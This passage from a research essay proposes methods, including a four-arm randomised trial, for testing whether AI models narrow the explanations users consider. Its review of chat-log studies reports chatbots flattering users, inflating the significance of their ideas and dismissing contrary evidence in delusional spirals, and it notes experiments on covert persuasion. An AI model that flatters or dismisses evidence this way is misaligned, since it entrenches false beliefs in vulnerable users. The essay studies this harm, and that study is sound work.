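The same analysis of WildChat gave a different result. People active on 25 days or fewer covered more purposes and subject areas over time, while the most active users showed no significant change. Hicke and Tomlinson warn that WildChat doesn't represent typical users. Its users resemble Copilot's most active ones, and many of its messages are near-identical prompts that look automated. WildChat also identifies people only by their IP address, so someone who changes networks can appear to be a new user, and several people sharing a network can appear to be one person. These problems also affect the two earlier studies of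 WildChat, although both filtered the data.

Copilot's users changed much more as a group than individually. For example, the share of conversations in which people asked for a piece of text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. A researcher who compared all January messages with all March messages could therefore find narrowing even if no individual had narrowed.

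*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the complete ChatGPT histories of 300 people, who obtained them under European data protection law and donated them. Each person had at least 100 conversations, and the average period of activity was nearly two years. The average entropy of each person's topics rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. If the researchers used natural logarithms, that is equivalent to a rise from 2.7 to 5.5 equally common topics.

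The two companies' users may have differed from the start. Karnam and colleagues recruited committed users, so their sample left out people who tried ChatGPT briefly and gave up. ChatGPT also gained new abilities over those years. Heavier use could also explain part of the increase, since people who have more conversations in a month tend to touch on more topics. Neither study provides good evidence about breadth of explanation, because the variety of things people ask about is a poor measure of how many explanations they consider for any one of them.

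### Logs from delusional spirals

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people's unusually worrying conversations with chatbots. They used a language model to label each message for features such as flattery or delusional content. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained sycophancy, and in 37.5% the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had great significance. Chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs, which could help false explanations persist.

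How the researchers chose participants limits what these figures can show. Some people volunteered because they felt a chatbot had harmed them, others came through a support group, and journalists referred a few. The researchers then excluded logs without signs of delusion, and had no comparison group of equally heavy users without such signs. The logs therefore can't show how common delusional spirals are, or whether the same chatbot behaviour is just as frequent in harmless conversations.

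*The Dynamics of Delusion* examined a nearly identical number of messages, also from 19 people, to see which earlier messages best predicted later delusional ones. The strongest and longest-lasting link was between the chatbot's own earlier and later delusional messages. On average, the earlier ones roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot would send another. They also predicted the user's delusional messages, but raised those odds by only about half.

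If the same happens in ordinary conversations, the manager's assistant might keep suggesting disengagement partly because it has already done so. She could test this by asking again in a fresh conversation with no access to earlier ones. But the cases studied were extreme, and the order of messages can't prove that one caused another. The labels also record what people wrote, not how strongly they believed it or what else they considered.

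### What people think but don't type

In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) measured part of the gap between people's messages and their thoughts. They asked 1,058 people to chat with an AI about two tasks of their choice and to note privately why they sent messages and what they thought of the replies. A language model then rated how fully the messages covered these thoughts, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The average was 3.22 for people's reasons and 2.00 for their reactions to the previous reply. The notes revealed about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, compared with only 450 in the messages.

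More capable software can't easily recover what people leave out. When three leading models tried to infer the private notes from the conversations, their guesses averaged 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions on a similar scale. Writing the notes may have changed how people thought, and the notes covered reasons and reactions, not hypotheses. Still, the results suggest that an explanation's absence from a chat log is weak evidence that the person has stopped considering it. The manager might leave out illness because she doesn't want to discuss a colleague's health with a chatbot, or because she asked him about it over lunch.

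The manager might also type a hypothesis that came from the assistant. If the assistant offers to list signs of disengagement and she replies "yes", the log will contain another message about disengagement, although she only accepted an offer. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of multi-turn conversations in which users followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%.

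Dropout can hide a change or make one appear. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, people whose phrasing varied more in their first few sessions kept using the site for longer. These people therefore made up a larger share of later sessions, which could hide narrowing in a simple average. The manager might also stop asking because she has solved the problem, and a log that ends in February wouldn't show whether she had.

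Model updates complicate the comparison further. If the assistant changes in February and the manager's messages change soon afterwards, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the new version or six weeks of use. Logs also don't include people who faced similar problems without an assistant, so they can't show how much the range of explanations she considers would have narrowed without one.

### Following one problem across sessions

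Researchers could measure frame narrowing more directly by following one problem through a person's sessions, rather than everything the person asks about. They would need complete histories from volunteers, as in the ChatGPT study, because internet addresses are too unreliable for tracking one person. Volunteers could identify which sessions concerned the same problem. A reasonable minimum might be four sessions over at least three weeks.

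For each session, coders would list the hypotheses in the person's first message. This is the nearest thing in a log to an unaided probe, although the person may be repeating what the assistant told them last time. Coders would see the sessions in random order and without dates, so that they couldn't expect later ones to be narrower. They would also record which hypotheses the assistant discussed, any new facts, and any reason the person gave for rejecting an explanation.

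Counting the hypotheses in the first message of each successive chat would be misleading, because people write less when they return to a familiar problem. By the sixth Monday, the manager may type only "Same again this week." A shuffle test would detect that her messages had become shorter or narrower but couldn't distinguish between the two.

Comparing hypotheses from the same message would be better. Suppose she mentions both boredom and overload one Monday, and the assistant discusses only boredom. If its replies narrow what she considers, overload should be less likely than boredom to reappear the following Monday, whereas shorter messages would make both less likely to reappear. But the assistant may have chosen boredom because she emphasised it, in which case she might have returned to it anyway.

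Researchers could use the randomness in a language model's replies to get around this. They could send her original message, with the same earlier conversation, to the same version of the assistant 50 times. If about half of the replies discussed overload, the reply she received had about an even chance of discussing it. Researchers could collect many such cases and compare what people wrote next.

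Suppose researchers find 400 cases, and the assistant discussed the hypothesis in half of them. If 50% of the discussed hypotheses reappear in the next session, compared with 35% of the ignored ones, the 15-percentage-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance and would be good evidence that the assistant's choice of what to discuss affects what people write a week later. Researchers should also report how often people gave a reason for dropping a hypothesis, because some hypotheses are dropped for good reason.

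This method would work only if researchers could recreate the conditions of the original reply, including the assistant's hidden instructions and any information it had stored about the user. Companies retire old versions of their assistants, so outside researchers would have to work quickly or get a company's help. The method would also require many volunteers, and none of the existing studies counted how often people return to one personal problem in separate sessions.

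Researchers could check how many explanations are missing from the messages by asking some volunteers, soon after a session about the problem, to list their current explanations without using the assistant. If the manager's latest message mentions only disengagement but she can still list illness, overload and unclear goals, then relying on her log alone would greatly overstate how far her thinking had narrowed.

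## What study could detect narrowing caused by an assistant?

Chat logs lack a comparison with similar people who have no assistant. Researchers can create a comparison by randomly assigning who uses which assistant, which makes the groups alike on average at the start. If the range of explanations they consider later differs between groups by more than chance would produce, the assignment caused the difference.

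### The effect to estimate

Suppose researchers recruit people who manage others and already use an assistant. For each person, write *B*ₐ for their breadth after eight weeks with an assistant that gives one interpretation, and *B*ₙ for their breadth after eight weeks with no assistant. The effect to estimate is the average difference across everyone in the study:

τ = average of (*B*ₐ − *B*ₙ).

A negative value means the assistant narrowed people's thinking. Each person reveals only one of the two quantities, but the group averages estimate both. The averages must include people who ignore their assigned assistant, because leaving them out would undo the randomisation.

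Researchers also need to separate harmful narrowing from narrowing that the evidence justifies. The simplest way is to give both groups the same evidence. The justified breadth *B*\* is then the same for both and cancels out of the difference in excess narrowing:

(*B*\* − *B*ₐ) − (*B*\* − *B*ₙ) = *B*ₙ − *B*ₐ.

An invented case lets researchers give every participant the same evidence, so they don't have to work out exactly what that evidence justifies. Participants read about the same fictional employee whose work is slipping, and each week they receive the same few new facts, which experts have judged to favour none of the five explanations. Participants can also discuss a problem of their own, but an assistant could change which facts they look for, so the groups' evidence could come to differ.

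### Four groups and a timetable

| Group | What people do each week after reading the new facts |
|---|---|
| One interpretation | Discuss the case with an assistant that favours the same explanation every week |
| Several interpretations | Discuss it with an assistant that offers three explanations, unranked and in random order |
| Ordinary use | Discuss it however they like with a standard assistant |
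| No assistant | Write private notes about the case for the same length of time |

Three explanations should be enough. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) showed 48 people either one AI-generated data analysis with an extreme result or several analyses with different results. People rarely suggested specific alternative analyses unprompted. They relied less on the extreme result when they saw several analyses, but nine helped little more than three. The explanations should be unranked because the radiologists who saw five ranked diagnoses often followed the top one when it was wrong.

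Reply length is hard to equalise between a group shown one explanation and a group shown three. The single diagnoses that Spitzer and colleagues showed averaged 63 words and the lists of five averaged 209, so people shown the lists also had more to read. If every reply in the new study had 200 words, a single explanation would be about three times as long as each explanation in a set of three. Researchers could vary length at random within both groups to see whether it affects the results.

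The no-assistant group also needs a problem to think about every week, because doing so could itself change which explanations people consider. In the three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people without an assistant had no such task, so the other participants differed from them both in using an assistant and in spending time on personal dilemmas.

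Before randomisation, everyone would spend four weeks using the ordinary assistant for unrelated tasks, such as planning a trip. This run-in would let people get used to the assistant, provide several baseline measurements, and let those who dislike the study leave before their departure could make the groups differ. Velez and colleagues enrolled 4,423 people, randomised 3,160 who were still active after such a period, and got final answers from 81% of every group. The drawback is that the results describe only people who persist. Velez and colleagues also randomised people within blocks of 20 who had similar opinions, habits and trust in the chatbot. Researchers could do the same here, but match people on the breadth of explanations they considered at baseline.

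During the eight weeks of discussion that follow, people would take an unaided probe each Monday before seeing new facts or opening the assistant. A random half of each group would take the probe only at the start, at the end and at follow-up, in case weekly questions keep alternatives in mind. After week eight, the researchers would switch off the study's assistant for everyone and repeat the probe four weeks later.

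Participants may not stick to the treatment. The manager could ask the one-interpretation assistant what else might explain the problem. An assistant that refused to answer would hardly resemble a real product, but one that answered fully would no longer be giving her one interpretation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) simulated users who asked a model to change its manner midway through a conversation. Models that followed written instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, while a model whose internal activations the researchers had altered directly shifted by less than 0.25. When the manager asks for other explanations, a reasonable compromise is to let the assistant name alternatives briefly and then return to its main explanation, and to record how often participants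 ask.

### Choosing the favoured explanation at random

Within the one-interpretation group, researchers can also randomly assign which of the five explanations each person's assistant favours. Given the same facts, one person reads every week that the employee is disengaged, another that he is ill and another that he is overworked. If the assistant narrows thinking, the explanations people stop considering should depend on which one their assistant favoured.

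For example, the researchers take everyone who listed illness on the first probe, before any assistant had discussed the case, and check who still lists it eight weeks later. Suppose they find the following.

| Weekly experience | Still list illness after eight weeks |
|---|---|
| Assistant favoured illness | 90% |
| No assistant | 65% |
| Assistant favoured another explanation | 45% |

Without an assistant, 35% of people stopped listing illness. The share was 20 percentage points higher among people whose assistant favoured another explanation, and this difference is the evidence of narrowing. The 25-point gap between the first two rows shows that repeated mentions kept illness in mind. Comparing only the first and last rows would give a gap of 45 points, more than half of which came from reminding people of illness rather than from making them stop considering it.

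The researchers then repeat the calculation for the other four explanations. Comparing each explanation with itself under different assignments accounts for some being more obvious than others. It also makes coincidences unlikely. Tiredness might shorten everyone's lists, but it probably wouldn't remove illness mainly when the assistant favours something else.

Using any assistant might still make people write shorter lists than taking notes would. Researchers could check this by giving a small extra group an assistant that restates the week's facts without interpreting them. To detect a ten-point gap, such as 65% against 55%, each group would need about 375 people who had listed illness at the start. Analyzing all five explanations together would reduce that number.

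Researchers should report survival and total breadth separately, because explanations that some participants gain from the assistant could offset those that others lose.

Participants might also reasonably treat the assistant's opinion as some evidence the first time they see it, because they don't know that the researchers chose it at random. Telling them that the assistant has seen only the facts they have read would limit this. The later weeks are more informative than the first, because repeating the opinion adds almost no evidence.

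Researchers have already used parts of this test. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied people writing about social media with an assistant that took either a positive or a critical view of it. Across 1,291 writing sessions, people who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text that people had accepted directly. Writers interviewed for the study felt in full control. But each person wrote only once, with the assistant present, so the study could not measure which topics they would have left out when later writing alone.

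The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. The experiment recorded one rating per mammogram, not the alternatives the radiologists considered. Starting with ten correct suggestions probably made them more trusting than ordinary use would, which is a reason to leave the assistant unmodified during the initial period of use in a study of narrowing.

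### Randomising problems within each person

Researchers could also use each person as their own comparison. The manager names four real problems, such as one each about work, family, money and health. The researchers randomly pick two for her to discuss with the assistant, and she doesn't discuss the other two with it. If she and many other participants end up with fewer explanations for the discussed problems than for the other two, the assistant is the likely cause.

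Comparing each person's own answers across the four problems requires far fewer people than comparing separate groups, because someone who tends to write long lists does so for all four. If the breadth of a person's explanations on any two problems has a correlation of 0.5, a study of about 390 people in total could detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Comparing separate groups without baseline measures would take about 1,570 people in each group.

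Comparing discussed problems with undiscussed ones underestimates narrowing if it spills over from one to the other. Suppose the assistant leads people to consider 0.5 fewer hypotheses on the problems they discuss, and a habit of settling for one explanation makes them consider 0.2 fewer on the rest. The researchers would find a difference of only 0.3. To measure spillover, they could also randomise how many problems each person may discuss, with some people discussing none. If people who discuss some problems consider fewer hypotheses on their undiscussed ones than people who discuss none, narrowing has become a habit.

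Real problems also come with different evidence, so this design can't establish whether the narrowing was warranted. It would be unethical, too, to tell people every week that a randomly chosen explanation accounts for their spouse's behaviour. So the shared case gives the clearer test of cause, and randomising problems can then show whether the result holds for problems people care about.

### The statistical model

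Weekly probes give up to nine measurements per person, counting the one at the start. A mixed-effects model uses all of them while recognising that measurements from one person tend to be alike. For a comparison of two groups, the model is

*B*ᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁*A*ᵢ + β₂*t* + β₃*A*ᵢ*t* + *u*₀ᵢ + *u*₁ᵢ*t* + εᵢₜ.

*B*ᵢₜ is the breadth of person *i* in week *t*, and *A*ᵢ is 1 for people in the one-interpretation group and 0 for people with no assistant. β₀ is the average starting breadth without an assistant, and β₁ is the difference between the groups at the start, which randomisation should make close to zero. β₂ is the average weekly change in breadth without an assistant. The quantity of interest is β₃, the arm-by-week term, which is the average weekly change with the assistant minus the average weekly change without one.

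Suppose β₂ is −0.05 and β₃ is −0.04. Over eight weeks, the average number of hypotheses falls by 0.40 for people without an assistant and by 0.72 for people with one. The assistant causes the difference of 0.32, so τ is −0.32. With all four groups in the model, each assistant group has its own β₁ and β₃.

The term *u*₀ᵢ is the difference between a person's starting breadth and the group average, and *u*₁ᵢ is the same difference for their weekly change. The term εᵢₜ is the part of that week's result that the other terms don't explain. Kirk and colleagues fitted a model of this form to four weeks of conversations. The plan for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* included individual slopes, but the paper's reported weekly models let only the starting levels differ. If people do change at different rates, leaving out their slopes usually makes β₃ look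 more precise than it is.

One person's slope is β₂ + β₃*A*ᵢ + *u*₁ᵢ. These slopes can be used to test whether people vary more in one group than in another, but they are less reliable for identifying who has narrowed. Kirk and colleagues sorted people by whether their slopes rose or fell and classed 23% as wanting the AI more while liking it less. Under this method, a slope slightly below zero counts the same as a steep decline, and by chance alone about half of a group with no real change would appear to be narrowing. If a breadth probe had a standard deviation of 1.7 hypotheses and a test-retest correlation of 0.6, analysing the manager's nine probes on their own would leave her eight-week change uncertain by about 2.2 hypotheses either way.

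In this model, each person changes at a steady rate. If the effect builds up in the first few weeks and then levels off, as the effect of repeated persuasion might, a straight line would describe it badly. Researchers should also estimate the gap between the groups separately for each week.

### How many people?

For a comparison of two equal groups at a single time, the number of people needed in each is approximately

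*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²,

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power). An effect of 0.1 standard deviations requires about 1,570 people per group. If the standard deviation is 1.7, that effect is 0.17 hypotheses, as if one person in six had lost one.

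Adjusting for baseline breadth removes much of the variation between people, which multiplies the required sample size by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the baseline and final measures. With a correlation of 0.7, the required sample falls to about 800. A single baseline probe might correlate at only 0.6 with the final one, but averaging four probes from the run-in would raise the correlation to about 0.72, if people's breadth is otherwise stable. Velez and colleagues adjusted for six earlier measures of opinion, among other things, and estimated the effect of covert persuasion to within 0.035 standard deviations with 2,566 people. Without adjustment, the margin could have been as wide as 0.08.

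Incomplete exposure increases the required sample size much more. If only 60% of people encounter the assistant's interpretation, as with the covert arguments about basic income, an effect of 0.1 among them becomes 0.06 across the whole group. Detecting that smaller effect requires about 2.8 times as many people (1/0.6²).

| People needed per group | No baseline measure | Baseline correlated at 0.7 |
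|---|---|---|
| Everyone exposed | 1,570 | 800 |
| 60% exposed | 4,360 | 2,220 |
| 60% exposed, and 20% drop out | 5,450 | 2,780 |

Four groups of 800 would require 3,200 people, about as many as Velez and colleagues randomised after inviting 4.97 million registered voters. At the same rate, four groups of 2,220 would require about 14 million invitations. This is a strong practical argument for the shared case, where everyone in the group receives the interpretation.

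Smaller studies could easily miss the effect. Zhao and colleagues planned their study to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, which requires only about 175 people per group by the same formula. A study of that size would have about a 15% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

### What could distort the result

Longer studies lose more participants. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), only 439 of 1,182 users of a companion service answered a second survey about a year later, and 108 of them had stopped using chatbots. Common statistical corrections assume that the recorded information explains who leaves, which would be wrong if people quit because they could no longer think of anything to write. Researchers can instead calculate how different the missing people would have to be to overturn the result. Suppose 20% leave each group, and among those who stay, the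 assistant group averages 0.17 fewer hypotheses than the other group. For the true effect to be zero, the people who left the assistant group would need to average 0.68 more hypotheses than those who left the other group.

People may also use other AI systems. If a fifth of the no-assistant group discussed the case with a system that had the same effect as the assistant, the measured difference would shrink by a fifth, and the study would need 56% more people to detect it as reliably. Software that blocks access, like that used in the deactivation experiment, would help. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial of relationship advice in which adjusting for recorded outside use did not change the results. Such an adjustment is a useful check but shouldn't replace the main comparison, because being assigned an assistant may lead people to use other AI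 systems.

A model update partway through the study could change the assistant being tested. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* used a single dated snapshot of GPT-4o throughout, and Velez and colleagues did not change their persuasive instructions after treatment began. If the study uses an ordinary assistant that the company may replace at any time, researchers can start participants in different months. An update would then reach some people in their second week and others in their seventh, which separates its effect from that of prolonged use. Qiu and colleagues found trends in the diversity of people's messages even without updates, so researchers need to study every group over the same dates.

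An assistant that remembers last week's diagnosis could strengthen narrowing by building on it. To test this, researchers could switch memory on for a random half of each assistant group and keep all other instructions identical. In a study by Akbulut and colleagues, the assistant with memory was also told to personalise its replies. This is probably why, after the first session, people using it were less willing to take its advice, by 0.35 standard deviations, although it had nothing to remember yet. Over the study's five days, repeated use changed people's impressions more than memory did. Kirk and colleagues found mostly no effect of memory over four weeks, but neither study measured the range of explanations people considered.

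The main test should compare the effective number of hypotheses in the one-interpretation and no-assistant groups. If the researchers divided the 5% error rate equally among all three comparisons with the no-assistant group, they would need about 1,070 participants per group instead of about 800. Kirk and colleagues grouped their other outcomes into families and limited the expected share of false positives among the significant results within each family. That approach would suit survival, confidence and the number of plausible hypotheses.

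### Consent, preregistration and stopping rules

Participants must consent without knowing which explanation their assistant will favour, but they can be told that an assistant may be one-sided. Velez and colleagues told people beforehand that they might encounter persuasive information, without naming the topic. At the end, researchers should tell each participant their assignment and go through all five explanations, in case a manager has started to think her own staff resemble the fictional employee. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed everyone, including people who had left early, and let them delete their data.

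A pilot can catch unexpected problems. When Akbulut and colleagues piloted their system with 119 people, the model sometimes made conversations more emotional, so they rewrote its instructions. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants could press a "Report Harm" button to end a conversation and alert the team, though they used it only for technical faults. In a study of narrowing, someone outside the research team should be able to stop a person's participation, or the whole trial, if people act on a one-sided interpretation in their own lives.

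Researchers should not stop the study early because the results look good. If they tested the main outcome at five evenly spaced points and stopped at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive would be about 14% instead of 5%. They should also commit to the follow-up whatever the first results show, because without it they can't tell a temporary change from a lasting one.

Before anyone sees outcome data, researchers should publicly file a plan that fixes the main comparison, the coding rules, the smallest effect that matters and what they will do if exposure is low. Velez and colleagues reported six departures from their plan, including features they added to make economic topics come up more often. They had also planned to run one check before exporting any outcomes, but they ran it about eleven hours after the final survey opened, when they had already seen preliminary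 results. Because they disclosed these changes, readers can judge whether the changes matter.

### What each result would mean

The researchers need to decide in advance the largest effect they would consider too small to matter. Suppose they choose 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. With 800 people per group and a correlation of 0.7 between baseline and final scores, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.07 standard deviations on either side of the estimate.

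| Difference from the no-assistant group, in standard deviations | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 95% interval entirely below zero | Narrowing |
| 95% interval entirely above zero | Widening |
| 90% interval entirely between −0.1 and 0.1 | No effect worth caring about |
| None of these | Undecided |

The third rule uses a 90% interval because that is equivalent to two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. An estimate of −0.12, with an interval from −0.19 to −0.05, would count as narrowing. An estimate of −0.02 would count as no effect worth caring about, because its 90% interval runs from −0.08 to 0.04. An estimate of −0.05 would be inconclusive. If the true effect were zero, a study of this size would have about a 75% chance of ruling out an effect worth caring about, and about 875 people per group would raise that to 80%. In a much larger study, an interval could lie entirely between −0.1 and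 zero, which would mean the narrowing is real but too small to matter.

A finding of narrowing should also require that the explanations people lose in the shared case depend on which one their assistant favoured. If average breadth fell but people lost the same explanations whatever their assistant favoured, the more likely cause would be something else about using an assistant, such as writing less. Widening should count only if experts find the added explanations plausible. A finding of no effect is convincing only if most people can say which explanation their assistant favoured, since otherwise they may not have paid attention to it.

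The ordinary-use group shows whether the result applies to existing products. If only the one-interpretation assistant narrows people's thinking, designers learn what to avoid, but there is no evidence that existing products do this harm. If both assistants do, the manager has reason to change how she uses hers.

The probe four weeks after the assistant is switched off shows whether people recover. Zhao and colleagues found that people who had given up AI for two weeks still reported using it less two weeks later, so researchers should record everyone's AI use during those four weeks. If the gap between the groups has closed by then, the assistant reduced the explanations people considered only while they were using it. If the gap remains, the effect is more lasting, and the probes on unrelated problems would show whether it extends beyond the fictional employee.
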